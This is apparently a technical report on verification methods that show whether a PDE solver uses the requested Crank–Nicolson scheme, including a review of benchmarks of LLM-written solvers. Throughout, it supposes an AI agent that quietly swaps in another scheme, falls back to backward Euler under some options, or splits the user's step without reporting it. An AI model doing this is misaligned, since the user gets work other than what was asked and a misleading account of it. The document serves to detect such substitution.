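With larger time steps, the error can even grow as Δt shrinks. On the same grid, Crank–Nicolson's error is 0.123% with Δt = 0.1, 0.185% with Δt = 0.05 and 0.200% with Δt = 0.025. The formula gives p = −0.59 for the first pair. The central difference makes the computed rod cool slightly too slowly and Crank–Nicolson makes it cool slightly too fast, so the two errors partly cancel. A smaller time step reduces this cancellation. Bishnu and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with forward Euler and a first-order spatial formula for a travelling wave. On a grid of 256 cells, a time step of 0.0001 gave a larger error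 than a step twenty times as long. They checked five standard textbooks and found no discussion of the combined effect of time step and grid spacing.

Published order tests often use steady manufactured solutions, which cannot reveal the time integrator. In *OpenSBLI*, Jacobs, Jammy and Sandham (2016) tested a program that generates finite-difference solvers. They ran spatial formulas of order 2 to 12 with a third-order Runge–Kutta method until the solution was steady, keeping the time step very small to limit its influence. Forward Euler, which OpenSBLI also offers, would have settled to the same values as long as it remained stable.

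Coelho, Vitral and colleagues (2020), in *Numerical scheme for solving the nonuniformly forced cubic and quintic Swift-Hohenberg equations*, tested a Crank–Nicolson-type scheme for an equation that models how patterns form. In the abstract, they report second-order accuracy in both time and space. But they set the growth rate in their manufactured solution to zero, so the solution did not change with time, and the measured orders are evidence only of the scheme's accuracy in space.

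### Measuring time and space separately

The most direct remedy is to make the spatial error negligible and then refine Δt alone. For Crank–Nicolson with Δt = 0.1, keeping the rod's spatial error a hundred times smaller than its time error takes about 310 intervals, and halving Δt doubles that number. This takes little computation for a rod but a great deal in three dimensions.

Veluri and colleagues avoid the expense by subtraction. They keep the grid fixed and run three time steps, each smaller than the last by the factor r. The spatial error is the same in all three runs, so it drops out of the differences:

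q = ln((E₁ − E₂)/(E₂ − E₃)) / ln(r)

With 20 intervals and time steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the results are:

| Scheme | Errors | Order from the first two runs | Order from all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crank–Nicolson | 0.123%, 0.185%, 0.200% | −0.59 | 2.00 |
| Backward Euler | 5.00%, 2.65%, 1.44% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The three-run formula recovers Crank–Nicolson's second order from errors that were rising. However, norms discard the sign of the error, so subtracting them gives a wrong answer if the error changes from positive to negative between runs. In that case, the tester should use signed errors at a single point.

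Three runs with a fixed time step and different grids measure the spatial order in the same way. Veluri and colleagues then refine both steps together, using the ratios r_t = r_x^(p/q) so that the time and space errors fall by the same factor. Here p is the spatial order and q is the time order. A test meant to detect a substitution should take p and q from the requested scheme. For Crank–Nicolson with central differences both are 2, so Δt halves when Δx halves. Using backward Euler's q = 1 would make Δt shrink with Δx² and hide the substitution again.

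Another approach removes the spatial error through the source term. Normally the tester calculates s = u_t − u_xx with the exact second derivative. If the tester uses the central difference Du instead of u_xx, the manufactured solution satisfies the spatially discretised equations exactly, and only the time error remains. For sin(x) cos(t) this changes one coefficient:

s = sin(x)(λ cos t − sin t), with λ = (4/Δx²) sin²(Δx/2)

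With 20 intervals, λ is 0.99795 instead of 1. Burman and colleagues used this method to measure the orders of 1.0034 and 1.9986, and needed only three mesh elements. *FrFNO* describes the same technique for its time order and the reverse for its spatial order, with the discrete time formula in the source term. The spatial test gave second order for diffusion alone and an order approaching one when the equation included an advection term with a first-order formula.

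The method assumes that the program uses the requested spatial formula. If the agent has replaced that formula too, some spatial error remains and the observed time order drops as Δt shrinks. The tester would then know that something is wrong but would have to test the spatial part to find out what.

### When a correct scheme appears to fail

Several causes other than a substituted method can produce a low observed order, so a low order alone does not prove substitution. The tester can usually identify these causes by changing one condition and repeating the test.

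Rounding error affects accurate schemes first. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, and refinement stops reducing the error once it is close to that limit. Jacobs and colleagues thought machine precision was the likely cause of an anomaly in their twelfth-order results. The expected error reduction supports this explanation. Each halving of the grid spacing should divide a twelfth-order error by 4,096, so the four halvings in their test should divide it by almost 3 × 10¹⁴. Burman and colleagues had the same problem with their fifth-order method at the smallest time step. They kept that run in their records but left its rate out of the average. For Crank–Nicolson on the rod, rounding is rarely a concern at ordinary step sizes.

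Loose solver tolerances are a more likely problem, because Crank–Nicolson requires solving a linear system at every step. If the program stops an iterative solver early, it leaves an extra error that does not shrink with Δt. If this adds 0.000005 to each of the Crank–Nicolson errors for y' = −y, the observed order is 1.76 from 20 to 40 steps and 1.30 from 40 to 80 steps. Roy recommends keeping both iterative and rounding errors at least a hundred times smaller than the error being tested.

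Dudson and colleagues' steady diffusion test may show the effect of too loose a solver tolerance. After several values very close to 2, the observed order fell to 1.894 on the finest grid, where the error was 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. The relative tolerance was 10⁻⁷, looser than the roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ required under Roy's rule. If tightening the tolerance restores second order, the time integrator did not cause the drop. A program that uses backward Euler stays first order at any tolerance.

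Integrators that choose their own time steps are harder to test because the user sets a tolerance instead of Δt. Dudson and colleagues assumed their adaptive integrators were correct and set tight tolerances to measure the spatial order. A tester who needs to know the time order should ask for a fixed-step option.

The grid can also lower the observed order. Veluri and colleagues obtained second order on a three-dimensional grid of mixed cell types, but less than first order on a more distorted version of it. They warn that a failed test indicates a coding error only if the refinement is systematic, meaning that the tester refines the whole grid by the same factor without reducing its quality. A uniform grid on the rod meets both conditions.

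Some time integrators lose order on stiff problems. Runge–Kutta methods calculate intermediate values within each step, and these are often less accurate than the final result. Normally their errors cancel at the end of the step, but in a stiff problem the cancellation can be incomplete. One example is y' = −10⁴(y − cos t) − sin t with y(0) = 1, whose exact solution is cos t. The two-stage Radau IIA method is formally third order, but on this equation it behaves as second order until Δt is well below 0.0001. Crank–Nicolson keeps its second order here because none of its intermediate values are less accurate than its final result. Stiffness of this kind is therefore a poor explanation for a measured order of 1 in a program that was supposed to use Crank–Nicolson.

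Boundary values that change with time can lower the order too. High-order Runge–Kutta methods may lose accuracy if the program inserts the exact boundary value at each intermediate stage. Crank–Nicolson needs the old boundary value at the start of the step and the new one at the end. If the program uses the old value for both, the boundary is one step late and the whole calculation becomes first order. The manufactured solution sin(x) cos(t) does not expose this error because it is always zero at both ends. A tester who gets second order with this function and first order with one that varies at the ends should check the boundary code before the time integrator.

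Some spatial schemes use limiters, which switch to a lower-order formula where the solution changes steeply, to prevent false oscillations. Many limiters also do this at smooth peaks. Bishnu and colleagues leave this loss of order out of their theory. WENO schemes, which blend several formulas according to the solution's estimated smoothness, can also lose order. The classic fifth-order version drops to third order at points where the slope is zero, such as the peaks of a sine wave.

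These losses don't always occur. In SU2's tests on a smooth solution, the schemes with and without a limiter all approached second order. Dudson and colleagues measured an order of 2.019 for a third-order WENO scheme, which they attributed to second-order formulas elsewhere in the calculation. They knew of no accepted way to verify such schemes fully with manufactured solutions. If a user has requested such a scheme, the tester can at least choose a function with no peaks in the region and see whether the order recovers.

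An observed order can also be too high. Coelho and colleagues' scheme is second order, but they measured orders from 3.95 to 3.999 with one manufactured solution, a wave whose length happened to make the leading errors cancel. With a longer wave, they measured orders from 1.995 to 1.9999. On the cooling rod, forward Euler would likewise appear to be fourth order in Δx if the tester kept Δt = Δx²/6 on every grid. An order well above the expected one calls for a second test with a different function or a different ratio of steps.

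If a program evaluates the exact formula instead of solving the equation, its errors are at rounding level on every grid, so the observed order p is undefined or meaningless. The absence of convergence is then useful evidence of the substitution.

### Convergence without an exact solution

Sometimes the tester has no exact solution and the program accepts no source term. An order test is still possible by comparing the program with itself. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the results of three runs, each with a step smaller by the factor r, then

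p = ln((f₁ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₃)) / ln(r).

A self-convergence test works because the unknown exact value is the same in all three runs and cancels, as it does in Veluri and colleagues' subtraction. On y' = −y with 10, 20 and 40 steps, the test gives an observed order of 0.96 for backward Euler and 2.00 for Crank–Nicolson. It can therefore reveal a first-order time integrator on the user's real problem, with its boundary conditions and coefficients.

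A self-convergence test can pass even when the results are converging to the wrong answer. Suppose the agent has used Crank–Nicolson correctly but made the rod's diffusivity ten percent too high. The program then solves y' = −1.1y and converges to 0.3329 instead of 0.3679, but the test still shows second-order convergence. Comparing the results with the exact solution would reveal the mistake, because the error would level off at about 0.035 as the step shrank.

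*FrFNO* also notes that refining the mesh establishes only self-convergence. Its reference solver passed an order test with manufactured solutions and was compared with a second, independently coded discretisation, which converged to the same limit. Such a comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both programs share, such as the same wrong diffusivity.

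## How often order tests catch a wrong scheme

An order test on the rod will expose backward Euler every time if Δt and Δx shrink together. It is harder to say how often order tests catch wrong schemes in general. Measuring this requires putting known faults into programs and counting how many the test finds. Researchers have done this with human-written code, but they were concerned with ordinary coding mistakes.

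### Blind tests

Salari and Knupp tested their procedure blind, meaning the person running the test did not know what was wrong with the code. They present the trials as a demonstration of the kinds of mistakes an order test can and cannot expose, which is different from estimating how often it catches them.

Salari and Knupp's central claim, that the procedure can identify any mistake that affects the order of accuracy, is nearly true by definition. If a mistake changes the order, a tester who works in the asymptotic range, with a solution that exercises the faulty term, will measure a different order. Salari and Knupp also conclude that the procedure gives high confidence of having found every mistake that stops the code from solving the equations correctly. That conclusion is less useful for detecting a substituted method, because Heun's method also solves the equations correctly.

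According to Roache, analysts new to the method tend to doubt that it can detect subtle faults. Those who still dislike it after many examples usually object that it is too sensitive. It can fail a code over a first-order formula at a single boundary point, even though that formula barely changes the size of the error.

Roache, however, does not treat an unexpectedly low order as fatal. The code is still usable, and the tester can call it verified at the observed order. By that standard, a backward Euler program is a verified first-order code.

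Roache also describes mistakes that the test misses, such as one that affects only how quickly an iterative solver converges. Suppose the program solves the Crank–Nicolson equations by the Gauss–Seidel method, which sweeps along the rod and uses each new value as soon as it is computed. If a mistake makes the program use old values throughout the sweep, it is running the Jacobi method instead. With 20 intervals and Δt = 0.1, reducing the iteration error by a factor of 10⁸ then takes about 80 sweeps instead of 40. The temperatures and the observed order still agree to within the solver's tolerance. Roache considers this a matter of efficiency and outside code verification. A user who asked for a particular linear solver because the real problem is large may disagree.

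An order test can also miss a loss of robustness. If a program solves the Crank–Nicolson equations by repeated substitution, the iteration converges on the 20-interval grid only for Δt below about 0.012. A tester who starts at Δt = 0.01 and refines from there will measure second order. At Δt = 0.1, which a direct solver can handle, the iteration diverges. The test runs should therefore include the user's own step size.

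Roache also excludes any approximation whose error does not shrink as the grid is refined, such as cutting off an unbounded region at a finite distance. If the user asks about a very long rod and the agent simulates a short one, the order test still passes because the manufactured solution supplies exact values at the cut.

### Four mistakes planted in Crank–Nicolson

On y' = −y, Crank–Nicolson multiplies y by (1 − Δt/2)/(1 + Δt/2) at every step. The table shows what happens to the error at t = 1 if someone damages the program in four different ways:

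| Change to the program | Error, 20 steps | Error, 40 steps | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000767 | 0.0000192 | 2.00 |
| Denominator uses Δt instead of Δt/2 | 0.141 | 0.143 | −0.02 |
| Loop stops one step early | 0.0188 | 0.0093 | 1.02 |
| Weights of ½ and ½ become 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.00176 | 0.00090 | 0.97 |
| Program takes two half-steps for each step | 0.0000192 | 0.0000048 | 2.00 |

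The order test catches the first three. The wrong denominator makes the program solve y' = −1.5y, so refinement does not remove the error. The altered weights move the scheme part of the way towards backward Euler, which is enough to make it first order.

The loop that stops early is more awkward. It uses the requested scheme but reports the solution one step too soon, which introduces an error proportional to Δt. The observed order of 1.02 could easily lead a tester to suspect backward Euler. Off-by-one mistakes like this are common in scientific code. Kelly, Gray and Shao, in *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, recall a case in which nine companies programmed the same algorithm and got nine significantly different answers. Most of the discrepancies came from coding mistakes, particularly "one-off" ones.

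The result of three out of four mostly reflects which mistakes were chosen, so it isn't a reliable detection rate. Adding three more variants of the mistake in the last row would change it to three out of seven. The same caution applies to any percentage from planted faults, including percentages for substituted methods.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, so engineers don't have to choose each mistake by hand. They then count how many of these mutants their tests detect. This is harder with numerical code, because even a correct program's output contains some error. The tester has to set a tolerance and can detect only the mutants whose error exceeds it.

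In *Using Code Mutation to Study Code Faults in Scientific Software*, Hook (2009) ran 1,155 tests on eight small numerical routines, using four classes of mutation. A few carefully chosen tests could be enough to show that a code was wrong. In *Mutation Sensitivity Testing*, Hook and Kelly (2009) add that tightening the tolerance is often more effective than running more tests. Kelly, Gray and Shao later confirmed the effect of the tolerance on a series of small MATLAB functions. They measured it with Hook's detection score, the percentage of revealable mutants that a set of tests detects at a given tolerance.

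The same is true of the cooling rod with 20 intervals and Δt = 0.01. Repeating that test with a one percent tolerance will never reveal backward Euler, but a half percent tolerance reveals it on the first run. With Δt = 0.004, even the half percent tolerance doesn't reveal it.

These studies scored tests by the size of the output error, so their results do not give the detection rate of an order test. *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, by Wu and Mitchell, comes closer because it planted faults in schemes of known order. Wu and Mitchell wrote three fourth-order programs: Simpson's rule for integrals, a cubic spline for interpolation, and the classic Runge–Kutta method for differential equations. They then wrote 40 faulty versions by hand, some based on mistakes they had seen from students. They kept all 40 convergent, though not always at fourth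 order, because a program that does not converge is easy to recognise as faulty.

One approach is to judge a program by how much small changes increase its error. A high-order scheme depends on carefully chosen coefficients that cancel the larger error terms, so almost any change should make it less accurate. A faulty program lacks some of that cancellation, so changes should harm it less. The two time integrators for the rod behave this way. Changing Crank–Nicolson's weights to 0.4 and 0.6 multiplies its error at 20 steps by about 23. Moving a tenth of the weight in backward Euler from the end of the step to the start reduces its error from 0.0090 to 0.0072.

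The method did not reliably separate correct programs from faulty ones. For Simpson's rule, three of the nine faulty versions were about as fragile as the correct program, and two were more fragile. Wu and Mitchell concluded that they could not use the method as an automatic test of correctness.

An order test would pass the two most fragile versions. One used a smaller step than the user had set, like the half-steps in the table. The other contained an added error proportional to h⁴, where h is the step size, and the error of Simpson's rule is also proportional to h⁴. Wu and Mitchell thought it debatable whether either program was buggy. *Rigorous Code Verification* states more generally that an order test does not reveal bugs of the same order as the scheme.

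The result of an order test also depends on how closely the observed order must match the expected one. Wu and Mitchell ask whether a fourth-order Runge–Kutta program is correct if its measured order is 3.95, or 3.89. In an earlier presentation, Wu (2018, *USRA Report*) deliberately added an error proportional to h³·⁵ to Simpson's rule and asked whether the resulting convergence was acceptable. Suppose the total error is h⁴ + 0.1h³·⁵. Halving h from 0.1 gives an observed order of 3.86, and halving it again gives 3.83. A test that accepts any order within 0.2 of 4 would pass this program, although its order approaches 3.5 as h shrinks.

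### From planted mistakes to substituted schemes

Some of these results also apply to substitutions. A lower-order substitute behaves like a planted mistake that lowers the order, and a different linear solver, run to the same tolerance, behaves like a mistake that only slows the code. Substituting Heun's method for Crank–Nicolson is like adding the h⁴ error to Simpson's rule, because neither change affects the order.

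But a substitute is usually a correct implementation of a different method, which makes it harder to detect from its output. At 20 steps, the wrong denominator in the table produces a 38 percent error, while backward Euler produces a 2.4 percent error. A test with a five percent tolerance would therefore catch the wrong denominator but miss backward Euler. Detection scores for random mutants may overstate how often substitutions are caught when the test measures only the size of the error.

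Order tests can catch a substituted method more easily than a planted fault. A planted fault can shift the order by any amount, as Wu's did, but the obvious substitutes for Crank–Nicolson are either first or second order throughout. A measured order of 1.0 is clearly wrong when the request implies 2.0. Substitutions in only one part of the program are harder to catch, because a first-order error with a small coefficient may not show until the steps are very fine.

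### Code that the test never runs

A large program may contain several schemes, and an order test checks only the ones it runs. In *Measuring Progress in Premo Order Verification*, Ober, Bond and Knupp (2006) set out to find how much of a production code such tests covered. Premo, a Sandia program for compressible flow, had more than 83,000 executable lines and 182 input keywords. Its developers had already found and corrected several coding mistakes through order tests.

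Ober and colleagues began with 16 tests and looked for gaps by using expert knowledge, tracing which functions each test called, and checking which input keywords it used. Each method found gaps that the others missed. The final suite had 52 tests, nine of which had passed with reproducible results. Most of the rest were incomplete or had not yet been run, so nine out of 52 measures progress on the suite, not how many faults the tests would catch.

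Passing an order test can be misleading. In one example, an outflow boundary condition passed when the flow was supersonic everywhere, but in the more general test, with both subsonic and supersonic flow, the results did not reach the asymptotic range. The test suite omits the easier test.

The same problem can arise in a much smaller program. An agent might deliver a rod solver that uses Crank–Nicolson for constant conductivity but falls back to backward Euler when conductivity varies with temperature. An order test with constant conductivity would pass, but the user's problem, with varying conductivity, would run backward Euler. The tester should use the same options as the user, and can trace the function calls to confirm that both runs follow the same code path.

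### Convergence tests on AI-written solvers

Two benchmarks have applied convergence tests to solvers written by language models. In *CodePDE*, Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to write solvers for five families of equations, including Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. They then checked whether successive solutions drew closer together on finer grids, and estimated the order of convergence.

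GPT-4o mini failed this test only 8.6 percent of the time, which Li and colleagues attribute to its defaulting to simple first-order methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 produced many more higher-order solvers, and their failure rates were still reasonably low. The compressible Navier–Stokes equations, which describe gas flow, were the hardest, with an average failure rate of 60.5 percent across the models.

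The result for GPT-4o mini shows the risk of using convergence as a pass mark. A model can do well by choosing the simplest scheme that works, which would be a substitution if the user had asked for a second-order scheme. The estimated order is more informative than the pass rate, but Li and colleagues measured it by refining the spatial grid, so it may not reveal the time integrator, especially if the solver ties its own time step to Δx².

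Their example prompt, for Burgers' equation, names no scheme, so the models were free to choose. Most relied mainly on finite differences in space and forward Euler in time. DeepSeek-R1 favoured spectral methods, which build the solution from smooth waves, with time steps that treat some terms implicitly and others explicitly. This suggests checking for forward Euler as a substitute, though a model's default may not predict what it does when the user names a scheme.

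On the reaction–diffusion equation, the reference solver had an error of 0.0023, while the twelve models in the main results had errors from 0.02 to 0.22, each on its best of 32 attempts. Because of this gap, Li and colleagues compared the programs and found that the reference solver used an exact formula for the reaction part, while the models' solvers typically used finite differences.

Li and colleagues also gave models the measured error of their solvers and asked for improvements. On Burgers' equation, Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced its best error from 0.000297 to 0.000106, compared with 0.000355 for the reference solver. Any change that lowers the error counts as an improvement in this setup, including a change of scheme. A user who wants Crank–Nicolson should therefore check the scheme again after an agent has improved the solver this way.

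The second benchmark, *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), sets a looser convergence test. It gave six models 24 programming problems from fluid dynamics. To succeed, a program had to run, come close enough to a reference solution, and have a smaller error after refinement in both space and time. The best models succeeded on about 14 percent of the problems. The convergence check did not measure the order of convergence, so a first-order solver could pass as easily as a second-order one.

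The accuracy requirement is also loose. Somasekharan and colleagues give full marks for a normalised mean squared error of up to 10 percent, which corresponds to a typical error of about 32 percent of the solution because the errors are squared. On the 20-interval rod, backward Euler can reach t = 1 in two time steps with an error of 21 percent, or 4.4 percent once squared. It would get full marks for accuracy, and it would also pass the convergence check because its error shrinks under refinement.

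Like Linghu and Wang, Somasekharan and colleagues deliberately accept any valid numerical method, because they want to know whether models can solve the problem.

Another part of CFDLLMBench comes closer to requesting a named method. Its prompts specify which solver to use in OpenFOAM, a widely used flow simulation package, and the model writes the input files. Success again depends on whether the simulation runs and matches the reference solution, but this time there is no convergence check. A separate score compares the text of the files with a reference set, but substituting a different time integrator would barely change it, because OpenFOAM sets the time scheme in a single entry and a typical case has 300 to 600 lines.

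The failure rates in both benchmarks are out of date because the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Testing newer models would update the rates, but neither benchmark requests a particular scheme, so the convergence tests still could not count substitutions or measure the share that an order test would catch.

Directly measuring the share of substitutions that order tests catch would require programs written for requests that name a scheme. Some programs would use the named scheme and others a substitute, and the testers would not know which were which. The substitutes should be ones that agents actually deliver, because a set with mostly backward Euler would make the order test look almost perfect, while one with mostly Heun's method would make it look useless. Faithful programs are just as necessary, because a tester could catch every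 substitution by rejecting every program.

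## Telling apart schemes of the same order

An order test cannot distinguish Heun's method from Crank–Nicolson because both are second order. On y' = −y, Heun's error at t = 1 is 0.000662 with 10 steps and 0.000159 with 20, which gives an observed order of about 2.06, close to the expected 2. On the rod, however, Heun's method becomes unstable when the time step exceeds half the squared grid spacing. To detect the substitution, the tester has to measure something other than how fast the error shrinks.

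### The size and sign of the error

The two schemes have different error constants, with opposite signs.

On y' = −y with step h, one step of Crank–Nicolson multiplies y by (1 − h/2)/(1 + h/2), and one step of Heun's method multiplies it by 1 − h + h²/2. The exact factor is e⁻ʰ, whose logarithm is −h. The logarithms of the numerical factors are:

- Crank–Nicolson: −h − h³/12 − …
- Heun's method: −h + h³/6 + h⁴/8 + …

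Reaching t = 1 takes 1/h steps, so the total logarithm is −1 − h²/12 for Crank–Nicolson and −1 + h²/6 for Heun's method, plus smaller terms. Crank–Nicolson's relative error is therefore about −h²/12, which means y decays slightly too fast, while Heun's is about +h²/6, which means y decays slightly too slowly.

To use this, the tester keeps the sign of the error (computed minus exact), divides by the exact value and then by h²:

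| Steps | Crank–Nicolson | Heun's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.0834 | 0.180 |
| 20 | −0.0834 | 0.173 |
| 40 | −0.0833 | 0.170 |
| 80 | −0.0833 | 0.168 |
| Theory | −1/12 ≈ −0.0833 | 1/6 ≈ 0.1667 |

Even the 10-step run is enough to tell the schemes apart. A result with the right sign but a quarter of the expected size suggests that the program takes two half-steps for every step the user sets.

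Bishnu and colleagues derive the matching one-step coefficients for general equations. They also point out that, at practical step sizes, a high-order method with a large coefficient can be less accurate than a low-order method with a small one.

On the rod, the spatial error hides this difference. The tester can remove the spatial error by comparing the output with e^(−λt) sin x, where λ = (4/Δx²) sin²(Δx/2) as before, at full precision. With 20 intervals and Δt = 0.01, the remaining time error at t = 1 is −0.0008 percent for Crank–Nicolson and +0.0017 percent for Heun's method.

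The leading error constant does not identify every scheme. If a program solves the Crank–Nicolson equations by repeated substitution and stops after two passes, its leading error matches Crank–Nicolson's in both size and sign, but the resulting scheme is explicit and has a limit on the time step.

### The equation that the program actually solves

Another way to describe these errors is with a modified equation, which *Modified equations and the Basel problem* (2015) defines as a differential equation whose solutions pass through the numerical values at every step. For y' = −y with h = 0.1, the values from Crank–Nicolson lie on a solution of y' = −1.00083y, and those from Heun's method lie on a solution of y' = −0.99820y.

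The idea also works for nonlinear equations. *Canards in modified equations for Euler discretizations* (2023) derives the first correction for forward Euler on y' = f(y), which is −(h/2)f'f. The program therefore follows y' = f − (h/2)f'f more closely than the equation it is supposed to solve.

For partial differential equations, the standard recipe comes from Warming and Hyett (1974), in *The modified equation approach to the stability and accuracy analysis*. They expand each term of the scheme in a Taylor series and then eliminate the higher time derivatives. For the rod, the leading terms are:

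- Crank–Nicolson: u_t = u_xx + (Δx²/12)u_xxxx + (Δt²/12)u_xxxxxx
- Heun's method: u_t = u_xx + (Δx²/12)u_xxxx − (Δt²/6)u_xxxxxx
- Backward Euler: u_t = u_xx + (Δx²/12 + Δt/2)u_xxxx

The error constants 1/12 and −1/6 reappear in front of the sixth derivative. *A critical analysis of the modified equation technique of warming and Hyett* (1990) objects that the full modified equation is not mathematically well defined, because it has infinitely many terms and nothing fixes its boundary conditions. This criticism does not affect the series for the logarithm of the factor per step. The test uses only that series, as calculated in the previous section.

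Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan turn the modified equation into a test in *Rigorous Code Verification*. The tester picks a manufactured solution, whose derivatives are known exactly, and puts those derivatives into the error terms of the requested scheme to predict the truncation error on a single grid. The tester then checks that the program's error on that grid matches the prediction. For a code that solves conservation of mass, Krueger et al. included enough terms to account for the entire error, down to rounding.

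A single step of y' = −y from y = 1 with h = 0.1 shows why the extra terms matter. Crank–Nicolson's error, the exact value minus the computed one, is 0.0000755. The predicted error is 0.0000833 with one term, 0.0000750 with two and 0.0000755 with three. The program that stops after two passes has an error of 0.0000874, so it fits the one-term prediction better than Crank–Nicolson itself does. The three-term prediction matches Crank–Nicolson's error to three significant figures but differs from the program's by 0.0000119.

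In *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, Krueger and colleagues applied the method to their own code for the shallow water equations. They also put a first-order mistake into a first-order scheme. The ordinary order test missed the mistake, but the combined method found it. They conclude that the method detects every coding mistake that affects the implementation of the scheme. Their example is good evidence that the principle works, but it doesn't show how often the method would succeed on large programs, where deriving the error terms is much more work.

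The check is also less reliable when the discrete equations are nearly singular, so that very different values satisfy them almost equally well. *Code Verification for Practically Singular Equations* (2022) shows that inserting the exact solution into such equations misses coding mistakes of certain orders, and that the error of the computed solution is a better measure.

Greater precision cannot distinguish Crank–Nicolson from the implicit midpoint rule on y' = −y, because the two methods give identical results on linear equations with constant coefficients. Crank–Nicolson averages the rates of change at the old and new values, while the implicit midpoint rule averages the values and evaluates the rate once. Anyone who can read the update line in the code will see this difference in seconds.

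### One step on y' = λy

The stability function R(z) is the factor by which a one-step time integrator multiplies the solution of y' = λy in one step, with z = λΔt. For Runge–Kutta methods, *Optimal stability polynomials for numerical integration of initial value problems* (2012) notes, it depends only on the method's coefficients. To measure it, the tester sets y = 1, chooses λ, takes one step and reads off the new value. The three candidates for the rod are:

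- Crank–Nicolson: (1 + z/2)/(1 − z/2)
- Heun's method: 1 + z + z²/2
- Backward Euler: 1/(1 − z)

| z | Crank–Nicolson | Heun's method | Backward Euler | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.90476 | 0.90500 | 0.90909 | 0.90484 |
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| −4 | −0.333 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.018 |
| −10 | −0.667 | 41 | 0.091 | 0.00005 |

The test needs more than one value of z, because Heun's method and backward Euler both return exactly one half at z = −1. Small values of z also work poorly, because every consistent scheme's factor is close to the exact one there. Large steps, which a careful user would avoid in production, are the most informative.

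The program that stops after two passes fails this test. Its stability function, 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/4, is 0.25 at z = −1 and −209 at z = −10.

*Many-Stage Optimal Stabilized Runge-Kutta Methods for Hyperbolic Partial Differential Equations* (2024) gives the general rule that the stability function of an explicit Runge–Kutta method is a polynomial, while that of an implicit one is a rational function, a ratio of two polynomials. A nonconstant polynomial grows without limit in magnitude as z becomes more negative. At z = −1,000,000, the stability function is −0.999996 for Crank–Nicolson, which is implicit, and about 500 billion for Heun's method, which is explicit.

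The tester can run the same test on the finished rod solver without calling the time integrator separately. On a grid of 20 intervals, the tester starts the rod at sin(19x), the shortest wave the grid can represent, with no source term. The central difference multiplies this wave by −161.1, so a step of Δt = 0.1 has z = −16.1. In that step, Crank–Nicolson multiplies the wave by −0.78, backward Euler by 0.058, and Heun's method by 115. Starting instead with a single warm grid point next to the end of the rod excites all 19 waves, so splitting the output into sine waves gives 19 values of R from one step.

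A tester should check the factor, not just whether the computation remains stable. *Polynomial Inequalities and Optimal Stability of Numerical Integrators* (Shaw, 2025) gives simple proofs of the stability limits of explicit methods. With m evaluations of the right-hand side per step, the best explicit method is stable on problems like the heat equation down to z = −2m². Heun's method uses two evaluations and reaches only −2, although −8 is possible. The best method with three evaluations reaches −18, so it would remain stable in the rod test above, but it would multiply the jagged wave by 0.40 instead of −0.78.

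A program could also stay stable by dividing the user's step into smaller ones without reporting it. Replacing the one large step with nine Heun steps would multiply the wave by 0.15. Each Heun step multiplies the wave by at least one half for any real z, so no number of such steps can reverse the wave's sign.

Crank–Nicolson barely damps jagged waves, so some programs deliberately begin with a few backward Euler steps to remove them. If the first step gives the wrong factor, the tester should measure the factor at a later step before concluding that the whole run uses a different scheme.

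Tests on y' = λy cannot separate methods that share a stability function, and many methods do. Heun's method and the explicit midpoint method, which takes a half-step with forward Euler and uses the rate found there, are both two-stage methods of order two (*Discovering New Runge-Kutta Methods Using Unstructured Numerical Search*, 2019), and both have R(z) = 1 + z + z²/2. More generally, *Strong stability of explicit Runge-Kutta time discretizations* (2018) explains that all explicit Runge–Kutta methods with as many stages as their order are equivalent to the Taylor series method on linear systems with constant coefficients.

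A nonlinear equation can. Here is one step of size 0.1 from y = 1:

| Scheme | y' = −y | y' = −y² |
|---|---|---|
| Heun's method | 0.90500 | 0.90950 |
| Explicit midpoint | 0.90500 | 0.90975 |
| Crank–Nicolson | 0.90476 | 0.90871 |
| Implicit midpoint | 0.90476 | 0.90890 |

If the delivered program is a twenty-line script, reading it is a quicker way to check whether it solves a linear system. The one-step test is more useful when the time stepping happens inside a large program or depends on options that the program sets while it runs.

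### Exactness on polynomials

Many numerical formulas are exact for polynomials up to some degree, and the first polynomial on which a formula fails can identify it. The test needs no grid refinement, because an exact formula should have only rounding error on any grid.

Rules for numerical integration are the simplest case. Simpson's rule, which uses both ends and the middle of an interval, and the two-point Gauss rule, which uses two carefully placed interior points, are both exact for polynomials up to x³. Both are also fourth order when a program applies them on many small intervals, so neither an order test nor a check on cubics can separate them. A test on x⁴ can, because its integral from 0 to 1 is 0.2, while a single application of Simpson's rule gives 0.2083 and a single application of the Gauss rule gives 0.1944.

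A tester can check a finite-difference formula more directly by applying the program's second-derivative routine to an array of zeros with a single 1 in it. The output contains the formula's coefficients. For the central difference on the 20-interval rod, they are 40.5, −81.1 and 40.5. A fourth-order formula would give five nonzero numbers. Reading the coefficients in the source code is quicker when they are written out there, but this check also works on a compiled routine.

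The manufactured solution t² x(π − x), which is quadratic in time and already useful against backward Euler, also distinguishes Heun's method from Crank–Nicolson. Heun's forward Euler guess falls short of the true value by Δt² x(π − x), which causes an error of Δt³ in each step. With 20 intervals and Δt = 0.01, Heun's error in the middle of the rod at t = 1 is about 0.00008, while Crank–Nicolson's is at rounding level.

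This test even separates Crank–Nicolson from the implicit midpoint rule, which evaluates the source term in the middle of the step. The midpoint rule's error is about half of Heun's, with the opposite sign. The tester should interpret that result carefully, however, because a program might average the curvature exactly as Crank–Nicolson requires and sample only the source term at the midpoint. Many users would accept this as Crank–Nicolson.

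The equivalent check for finite-element programs is the patch test. The tester builds a small patch of irregular elements, prescribes displacements on its edge that vary linearly with position, and checks that the interior displacements follow the same linear function exactly. An element that fails has a fault that refining the mesh may not remove. But a four-sided element that integrates its stiffness with four sample points and one that uses a single point plus a suitable correction for the deformations that point misses both pass. The two can behave very differently in bending, so detecting a substitution of one for the other requires a bending problem.

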